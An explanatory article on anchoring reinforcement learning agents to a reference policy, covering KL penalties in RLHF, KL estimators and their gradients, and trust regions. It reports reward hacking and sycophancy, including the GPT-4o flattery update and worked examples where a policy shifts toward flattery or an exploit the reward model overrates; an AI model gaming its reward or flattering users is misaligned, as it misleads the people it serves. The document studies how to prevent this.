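# Anchoring learning agents to a reference policy: KL penalties, trust regions and safe policy improvement

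## What is a learning agent anchored to, and against which errors?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Anchoring ties that behaviour to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the designers already know and trust to some degree. The tie may be a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's policy and the trusted one, a hard limit on that distance, or a rule that makes the agent copy the trusted policy wherever it has little data. Developers of language models have used such penalties since at least 2019, and researchers training simulated robots used related limits earlier.

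An anchor controls drift, the change in an agent's behaviour during training. Training is meant to cause some drift, but it can also cause changes that nobody wants. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread beyond that personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, and many examples containing them later turned up in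 the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

The goblins were harmless, but a flawed reward can do more damage. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Neither account mentions an anchor, so the two cases show the problem but not whether an anchor would have solved it.

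### The basic terms

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary of the field with a thermostat. The **state** is the current temperature of the room, and the **action** is to switch the heater on or off. The **policy**, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its **return** is the total reward that it can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less:

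J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The **advantage** of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return when it takes action a once and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For a thermostat that still flips its switch at random, turning the heater on in a cold room has a positive advantage.

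For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and use its scores as the reward. Because the reward model scores complete answers, Lambert treats the whole answer as a single action, with no later states and no discounting.

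Agents that act over many steps need one more term. The **occupancy measure** is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Up to a constant factor, the return is the average reward under this distribution. The distribution is useful because a slightly different early choice can lead an agent into states that another policy never reaches, even if the two policies choose almost identically in every state they share.

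Designers can rarely write down exactly what they care about, the **true reward**, so they train the agent on a **proxy reward** instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the example of a few autonomous cars that regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible. Once training optimises speed directly, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under the original policy.

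Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises such a proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy earns. The first condition excludes targets nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second makes the base policy's true reward the threshold, so a mediocre agent that still earns more than the base policy has not hacked its reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same threshold.

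The definition also contains the main argument for an anchor. It allows the proxy and true reward to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches, while the designers' evidence that the proxy works comes from situations the policy does reach.

### How far apart are two policies?

The formulas below measure the distance to be penalized. In them, p is the trained policy's distribution over outcomes x, q is the reference policy's distribution, and ln is the natural logarithm, so KL divergence is measured in nats.

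- Reverse KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))
- Forward KL divergence: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))
- Total variation distance: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/q(x)

Consider an agent that manages files and can either ask before it deletes one or delete it without asking. The reference policy deletes without asking in 1% of cases. After training, the agent does so in 10%. The four measures come to:

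- Reverse KL: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.14 nats
- Forward KL: 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.07 nats
- Total variation: ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09
- Chi-squared: 0.09²/0.99 + 0.09²/0.01 = 0.008 + 0.810 = 0.82

Now keep the trained agent as it is and make the behaviour rarer in the reference.

| Measure | Reference does it in 1% of cases | In 0.01% of cases | Never |
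|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.14 | 0.60 | infinite |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared | 0.82 | 99.8 | infinite |

Reverse KL becomes infinite in the last column because of one term, 0.1 × ln(0.1/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. It grows slowly, by only about 0.23 nats each time the behaviour becomes ten times rarer in the reference. If the reference deleted files without asking once in a billion cases, an agent that did it once in ten would be only 1.75 nats away. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio 0.1/q without the logarithm, so each such step multiplies it roughly by ten. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so in practice the reverse KL penalty is finite and sometimes rather small.

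Forward KL, by contrast, stays small when the agent takes up a new behaviour and becomes infinite when the agent completely gives up something the reference does. Total variation distance is the same in both directions, and the probability of any event differs between the two policies by at most this distance.

The usual penalty in RLHF is reverse KL, partly because it is easy to estimate. As Lambert describes, developers sample text from the model in training, compute each token's log-probability under that model and under the reference, and average the difference. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) instead limits each update using a KL divergence in which the old policy comes first, making it a forward KL in the terms used here.

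### Three anchors

A learning agent can be anchored to any of several reference policies, though papers often write as if there were only one. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the reference may be either the policy from the previous iteration or a fixed model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Work on learning from stored data adds the policy that collected the data. Each choice deals with a different error, even though the formulas can look nearly identical.

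A **fixed reference model** guards against errors in the reward. In RLHF, developers subtract a multiple β of the KL divergence between the agent and the reference from the reward, so the agent gains by moving away from the reference only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which calls the reference the "anchor policy", explains that the penalty keeps the agent's answers similar to those the reward model can score reliably. If the answers differ too much from these, the reward model may give high scores to gibberish.

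Anchoring to the **previous iterate**, the policy before the latest update, guards against steps that are too large. Even with a perfect reward, an agent has to estimate how much a policy change will help, using data from the states its current policy visits. Schulman and colleagues show that this estimate is accurate for very small changes and that its possible error grows with the distance between the old and new policies. Their method, TRPO, therefore restricts each update to a trust region around the current policy. The region moves with the agent after each update, so it does not usefully limit total drift. If each update can shift the policy by a total variation distance of 0.01, a hundred updates can take it to a distance of 1, where it shares no behaviour with the original. A trust region alone gives little protection against a bad reward, because the agent can reach the same bad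 policy in small steps.

The **baseline policy** guards against errors from sparse data. When an agent must learn from the stored records of an existing policy and cannot try anything new, some actions appear only a handful of times, and a few of these will look excellent by luck. An optimiser that searches for the highest estimate will tend to pick them. A method such as SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) follows the baseline wherever the records are too sparse. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish this setting, where the problem is poor coverage, from their own, reward hacking, where the problem is a misspecified reward. More records of the right kind would fix poor coverage but not a misspecified reward.

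| Anchor | Error it guards against | Typical method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | Proxy reward is wrong where the reference seldom goes | KL penalty in RLHF | Faults of the reference itself |
| Previous iterate | Update is too large for the estimate of improvement | Trust region (TRPO) | A wrong reward; slow drift over many updates |
| Baseline that collected the data | Too few samples of some actions | SPIBB | A wrong reward in the records |

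One training run can use several anchors. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason, limits each update relative to the previous policy and, in its original form, also penalises distance from a fixed reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent projects sometimes omit this penalty. Lambert's explanation, which fits the division above, is that a program checks the answer in many reasoning tasks, so developers worry less about errors in the reward and have less need for a fixed reference.

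The idea is older than language models. In 2002 Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one and guarantees a minimum improvement. TRPO extended that guarantee to policies in general. According to Lambert, researchers applied a KL penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, and KL control soon became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues with using the KL penalty against reward hacking, while others cite 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues for the same kind of objective. SPIBB belongs to a separate line of research on learning from stored data.

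### Keeping the agent out, and keeping behaviour in

An anchor can fail by letting the agent enter bad regions or by holding it to faults the reference already has, so both risks matter when assessing any method.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a penalty for moving away from a weak reference limits how good the final policy can become, while a smaller penalty weight β lets the agent exploit errors in the proxy reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in image generators. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduces reward hacking, but if that model produces poor images without its normal guidance technique, a strong penalty pulls training toward them. The paper proposes using the same model with guidance switched on as a better reference.

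An anchor holds common faults in place more firmly than rare ones. Under reverse KL, an agent that completely drops a behaviour found in a share u of the reference's cases moves −ln(1 − u) nats away from the reference. That is 0.01 nats for a habit in 1% of cases and 2.3 nats for one in 90%. Removing a rare fault therefore adds little penalty. But if the reward takes no account of the fault, nothing in the objective pushes the agent to remove it, because the penalty is lowest when the agent keeps each behaviour at exactly the reference's rate.

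This makes goblins in the fine-tuning data harder to deal with than goblins in the reward. A KL penalty toward a model trained on such data would treat goblins as normal behaviour. OpenAI removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI instead added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

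## What does a KL penalty toward a reference model do in RLHF?

With a KL penalty, RLHF reweights the reference model's answers. High-reward answers become more likely than they were under the reference model, low-reward answers become less likely, and a larger penalty coefficient β makes these changes smaller. The same β applies to every answer, however accurately the reward model scored it.

### From example answers to a penalised reward

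RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref, and in the last stage they train another copy, the policy π, with reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between the two policies is therefore zero when that stage begins.

In the middle stage, developers train the reward model r on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes. The Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in reward into a probability:

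P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If answer a scores 1 point higher than the other answer, a person should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of these predictions, so only differences in reward carry information. The comparisons are also noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another in only 68% and 72% of cases.

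In the final stage, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise this objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer sampled from π. The penalty subtracts β points of reward for each nat of KL divergence, so at β = 2 a divergence of one nat lowers the reward by 2 points.

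### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the definition of KL divergence gives:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, produces a proper probability distribution:

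π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this distribution, the objective becomes:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Because Z does not depend on π and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*.

Comparing two answers makes Z cancel and leaves the odds form:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

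The odds of answer a over answer b under the optimal policy are their odds under the reference, multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. At β = 1, this factor equals the Bradley–Terry odds that a person would prefer a to b. A smaller β exaggerates those preferences and a larger β mutes them. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

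Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested this in a small simulation with 100 possible actions, in which two separate groups of actions earned the reward. GRPO kept using both groups at every positive β. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, settled on whichever rewarded group the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the value of β.

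Solving the closed form for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancels again, so developers can train the policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives it from the same solution. DPO has no explicit penalty term, but it still uses a reference model and a β.

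### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. The model can point out the flaw (the sound answer), praise the plan (the flattering answer) or write a long list of confident headings with no advice. The reward model overrates such lists, so the third answer is an exploit. The numbers below are invented, but the probabilities follow exactly from the closed form.

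| | Reference | Proxy reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Flattering answer | 0.29 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.74 | | 0.95 | 1.49 | 3.53 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.06 | 0.48 | 3.49 |

At β = 1, for example, the three weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e⁰ = 0.29 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. They add up to 2.74, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the probabilities in the table.

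With the strong anchor (β = 2), the exploit remains rare, but the model still flatters the user almost one time in five. The reward model scores the sound answer 1 point higher than flattery, but that multiplies the odds in its favor by only 1.6. With the weak anchor (β = 0.5), flattery almost disappears and the exploit becomes the most common response. The exploit's odds relative to the sound answer start at 1 to 70, and its 3-point lead in reward multiplies them by 4.5 at β = 2, by 20 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.5.

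No intermediate value of β solves the problem. The sound answer is most likely at a β of about 1.8, where its probability is 0.76, only slightly above the 0.70 it had before training. When β is low enough to reduce flattery to 10%, the exploit's probability is already above 20%. Average proxy reward rises as β falls, so a developer who watched only that number would choose the smallest β.

If the reward model gave the exploit 0 points instead of 4, the weak anchor (β = 0.5) would work very well, and the sound answer would have a probability of about 0.95. The exploit is attractive because the reward model scores it too highly. The coefficient β only determines how far the reward model's scores, accurate or not, change the policy.

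### The penalty as a prior belief

Korbak and his co-authors read the closed form as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence to obtain an updated belief, the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. β determines how much evidence a point of reward provides. At β = 1, the exploit's 3-point lead over the sound answer counts as evidence of 20 to 1 for the exploit.

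Reinforcement learning then approximates the posterior. Since J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), every increase in the objective brings the policy closer to π*. Statisticians use the same procedure, variational inference, when a posterior is too complicated to compute. The objective divided by β is what they call the evidence lower bound.

On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is flawless. Without it, the optimal policy places all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. A model asked for a story would always write the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. Earlier researchers had seen milder versions in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

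The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear. The target could be the reference model with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Developers could reach that target without reinforcement learning, by discarding answers that contain swear words and sampling again. If they could recognise the exploit in the business-plan example, filtering it out the same way would leave the sound answer at 0.71 and the flattering one at 0.29, with the flattering answer no less likely relative to the sound one than before.

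Korbak and his co-authors go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, and that another method that minimises a divergence from a target works about as well as RLHF without being reinforcement learning. The first point has weakened since 2022 because, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, many recipes for training on verifiable rewards now use no KL term. Nicolicioiu and his co-authors suggest that such models do not collapse at once because training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the model usually remains close to its starting point. This also means that π* describes where training is heading and may poorly describe the model when developers stop.

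The 2022 paper acknowledges other gaps in the Bayesian account. The account does not explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as researchers at Anthropic had found, and it gives little help in choosing β. A more basic limit is that the evidence, a reward model's score, is only a prediction of what people prefer. Bayes' rule improves a belief when the evidence is sound, but a high score for an exploit makes the posterior worse than the prior.

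### Measuring the distance with samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum would run over every possible answer. Developers therefore average log-ratios over sampled answers. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ ln(π(yₜ|x, y₍<ₜ₎)/π_ref(yₜ|x, y₍<ₜ₎))

If the policy gives an answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, and the reference gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, the log-ratios are 1.10, −0.18 and 0, which sum to 0.92 nats. The sum can be negative for a single answer, but the average over many answers approaches the true KL divergence, which cannot be negative.

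The penalty can enter training in two places. Early RLHF systems put it **in the reward**. At each token, the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio from the token's reward and uses the result as an ordinary reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). GRPO instead puts the penalty **in the loss**, the quantity that training software minimises by computing its slope, or gradient, with respect to the model's parameters. The two placements can push the model in different directions.

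Developers also have a choice of formula. John Schulman, the lead author of the TRPO paper, described three estimators in an informal note that many programmers have followed. With ℓ for the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) of one sample, they are:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The k1 estimator is the definition of KL divergence applied to one sample. Its average is correct, but it varies widely and is often negative. The k2 estimator is never negative, but its average is wrong unless the two policies are close. The k3 estimator adds exp(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This term offsets part of k1's variation, and because it averages zero over the policy's own samples, k3's average is still correct.

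The table applies all three to the business-plan example, using the optimal policy at β = 1. The true divergence is 0.48 nats.

| | Sound (0.69) | Flattering (0.11) | Exploit (0.20) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.01 | −1.01 | 2.99 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| k2 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 4.48 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| k3 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 2.04 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

k3 is the best of the three estimators here for measuring the KL divergence, because its average is correct and its estimates vary the least. This helps explain why GRPO uses it.

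### Why a correct estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training depends more on the gradient of the KL divergence than on its value, and an accurate estimator of the value can still give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025) found this error in the pseudocode for GRPO and in widely used open-source projects.

The reason is that the KL divergence is an average over samples from the policy itself. A change in the policy alters the log-ratio of each sample, and it also alters how often each sample appears. For any estimator k whose average is correct, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

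∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π(y)]

When developers put the KL estimator k in the loss, the software treats the samples as fixed data and computes only E[∇k]. When they put it in the reward, the algorithm computes only the other term of the gradient of E[k], which is E[k ∇ln π(y)]. Either term alone may give the wrong gradient.

For k1, the half of the gradient that the loss captures is always zero. The reference is fixed, so the gradient of k1 is ∇ln π(y), and its average is Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise and, on average, does not hold the policy to the reference. Putting k1 in the reward gives the entire gradient, because the half it leaves out is zero.

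The business-plan example shows the size of these effects. The model assigns each answer a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The table below gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to each score, for the optimal policy at β = 1. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes an answer's score down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative.

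| Penalty | Sound | Flattering | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.01 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The k2 estimator has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Differentiating ½ℓ² gives ℓ ∇ln π(y), the same term that k1 contributes in the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains the same derivation. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the confusion may have arisen because developers chose an estimator for its accuracy as a measurement and overlooked that GRPO uses it as a loss.

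In the loss, k3 pushes back against the exploit with less than half the proper force. Its average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's samples. (Tang and Munos use the labels "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.) The two divergences have the same minimum, at π = π_ref, but they lead to different policies once a reward pulls the agent away. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is:

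π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y))

The constant c must make the probabilities add up to 1, and it has no general formula. In the business-plan example at β = 2, the resulting probabilities are 0.46 for the sound answer, 0.14 for flattery and 0.40 for the exploit. The intended penalty would have held the exploit to 0.05. A developer who sets β = 2 and uses k3 in the loss therefore gets a much weaker anchor against this exploit than the written objective implies.

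Tang and Munos show that even this protection is accidental. The extra term in k3 averages zero, so multiplying it by any number still gives an estimate of the divergence that is correct on average. But the gradient in the loss changes in proportion to that number. A multiplier of 2 doubles the penalty's effect, and a multiplier of 0 turns k3 back into k1 and removes the effect entirely.

Using k3 in the reward causes a different problem. k3 is positive both for answers that have become rarer than in the reference and for those that have become more common, so the algorithm discourages both. In the table, the exact penalty pushes flattery back up toward its original share, but k3 in the reward pushes it down slightly. In a one-step problem like this, minimising the k3 reward term lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL, so the penalty can eliminate behaviour found in the reference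 policy.

In an answer with many tokens, an early token affects which tokens follow, and so affects the later penalties. Suppose that one opening word leads to text on which the policy and the reference agree completely, while another leads to text on which they differ by 5 nats. If the penalty is in the reward, those 5 nats can count against the word that led to them, but if it is computed token by token in the loss, even with k2, the opening word is penalized only for its own log-ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss gradient-equivalent. This is true for a single choice, but over a sequence it holds only if the loss also accounts for each token's effect on later penalties.

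All these results assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, developers often make several updates with one batch of answers, so the policy changes while the samples stay the same. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, part of the documentation for its reinforcement learning library, k3 then no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction. Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO by multiplying k3 by the importance weight w = π(yₜ)/π_old(yₜ), where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. The weight also corrects the gradient. At the first update w equals 1, but its gradient is ∇ln π(yₜ), which supplies the half of the KL gradient that the loss would otherwise miss.

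*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a different fix, k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. However, k3+ is still biased when the samples are out of date. Zhang's weighted version remains correct with such samples, but only for the per-token penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain that an exact correction for whole answers requires the product of all the token weights, which varies greatly in long texts.

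### Does the choice matter in practice?

The evidence suggests that some combinations are plainly harmful and that the difference between the two reasonable ones depends on the setting.

Tang and Munos began with a simulated choice among 100 options. When they tried to minimise the divergence alone, it grew over time with the k1 loss and fell more slowly with the k3 loss than with a correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with the k3 loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

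Their experiments with language models gave mixed results. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and compared how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference. The k3 loss and the correct gradient performed about equally well, probably because the model stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly the same. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started far apart. The k3 loss made little progress in reducing this divergence. Correct token-level gradients did reduce it, and gradients that accounted for later tokens did so faster. If k3 fails mainly at large distances, it is weakest when the policy is far from the reference and the penalty is most needed.

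Shah, Obando-Ceron and their co-authors ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3, in the reward and in the loss, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Gradient of the intended reverse KL | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs; otherwise similar to no penalty |
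| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong, but close to forward KL | Stable |

Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward gave higher average accuracy than k3 in the loss for both Qwen and Llama, in mathematics and in the sciences. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16% higher in mathematics but only 4% higher in the sciences. *What Broke & Why* recommends k1 in the reward partly because of its large advantage outside the training subject, but the Llama result shows that this advantage is not large for every model.

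These results are better evidence about accuracy than about safety. A program checked the answers against known solutions, so there was no flawed reward model to exploit, and lower values of β gave better results. The comparison also used the same β for each method, but the same β can anchor the model more strongly under one penalty than under another. In the business-plan example, with β = 2, the exploit appeared 5% of the time under one penalty and 40% under the other. Some of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from how far each method let the model move from the reference.

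Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which one set of machines generates answers while another updates the model, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. None of the four methods has a correct gradient in this setting, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable in cases where it broke down without a penalty. A KL penalty can evidently stabilise training even when it does not optimise the stated objective.

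Readers cannot tell from β alone how a model was anchored. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to record the estimator and its placement alongside the other training settings. The reward scale belongs on that list too.

### Coefficients that adjust themselves

The first researchers to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, did not fix β. They chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. The RLHF Book gives the rule:

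eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + K eₜ)

The error eₜ is the gap between the policy's KL and the target, as a proportion of the target. Clipping limits it to 20% in either direction, and the constant K determines how quickly β responds. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the policy has reached 9 and K is 0.1. The error is 50%, clipped to 20%, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stayed at 9 nats, β would take 35 updates to double. The policy can therefore remain beyond the target while β rises, so the target is not a hard KL budget.

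With a controller, developers don't need to know the scale of the reward. If every reward in the business-plan example doubled, a fixed β of 1 would act like a β of 0.5, and the exploit's share would rise from 20% to 85%. A controller with a KL target of 0.48 nats would raise β to 2 and restore the original policy.

The same rule weakens the anchor whenever the policy's distance from the reference is below the target. In the example, the policy is most likely to give the sound answer at a distance of less than 0.1 nats. With a target of 3.5 nats, the controller would keep lowering β well past that point, until β reached about 0.5 and the exploit accounted for 85% of answers. The controller adjusts β using only the total distance, which doesn't show whether the policy moved toward better answers or toward an exploit.

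Practitioners have since returned to simpler settings. According to the RLHF Book, the open-source training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and another codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty directly in the loss.

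## What do trust regions guarantee about each update?

With a tight enough trust region, an update cannot lower the agent's expected return. This guarantee covers one update at a time and only the reward used in training. Practical methods relax it so that agents learn at a useful speed.

### Why advantages from the old policy mislead

Suppose an agent frees up disk space by deleting files. It first chooses whether to back up the files, then whether to check each one before deleting it. The current policy always does both and earns 0 points. Skipping only one saves time and earns 1 point, but skipping both destroys files that people needed and earns −10.

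Under the current policy, each shortcut has an advantage of 1. Skipping the backup does no harm because the policy goes on to check the files, and deleting quickly does no harm because a backup exists. If a new policy takes each shortcut with probability α, these advantages predict a gain of 2α. The actual gain is:

2α(1 − α) − 10α² = 2α − 12α²

At α = 0.01, the predicted gain of 0.020 is close to the true gain of 0.019. At α = 0.5, the predicted gain is 1 point, but the true result is a loss of 2 points. The advantages are correct, but they describe quick deletion on a disk with a backup. The new policy often deletes quickly on a disk without one, a state the old policy never reaches.

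The general relation is the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford used in 2002. For an old policy π and a new policy π′:

J(π′) = J(π) + E_π′[Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ)]

The proof starts from the advantage of an action, which on average equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. When these terms are discounted and added up along a path, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the new policy's return minus the value of the starting state, and that starting value averages J(π).

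In this identity, the advantages belong to the old policy but the states come from the new one, and nobody can sample those states before making the update. Trust region methods therefore use a surrogate objective, which takes the states from the old policy and only the actions from the new one:

L(π′) = J(π) + E_{s∼π, a∼π′}[Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ)]

The surrogate L has the same value and slope as the true return J at π′ = π. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J, but the slope doesn't determine how small the step must be.

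### A lower bound on the new return

Kakade and Langford answered that question for conservative policy iteration, where the share α mixed into the old policy comes from π*, the policy that maximises the surrogate:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π_old(a|s) + α π*(a|s)

In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the result is:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest expected advantage that π* has in any state. Mixtures are awkward in practice, because an agent built from neural networks would have to keep a growing collection of them. The TRPO bound covers any two policies:

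J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

In this version, α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

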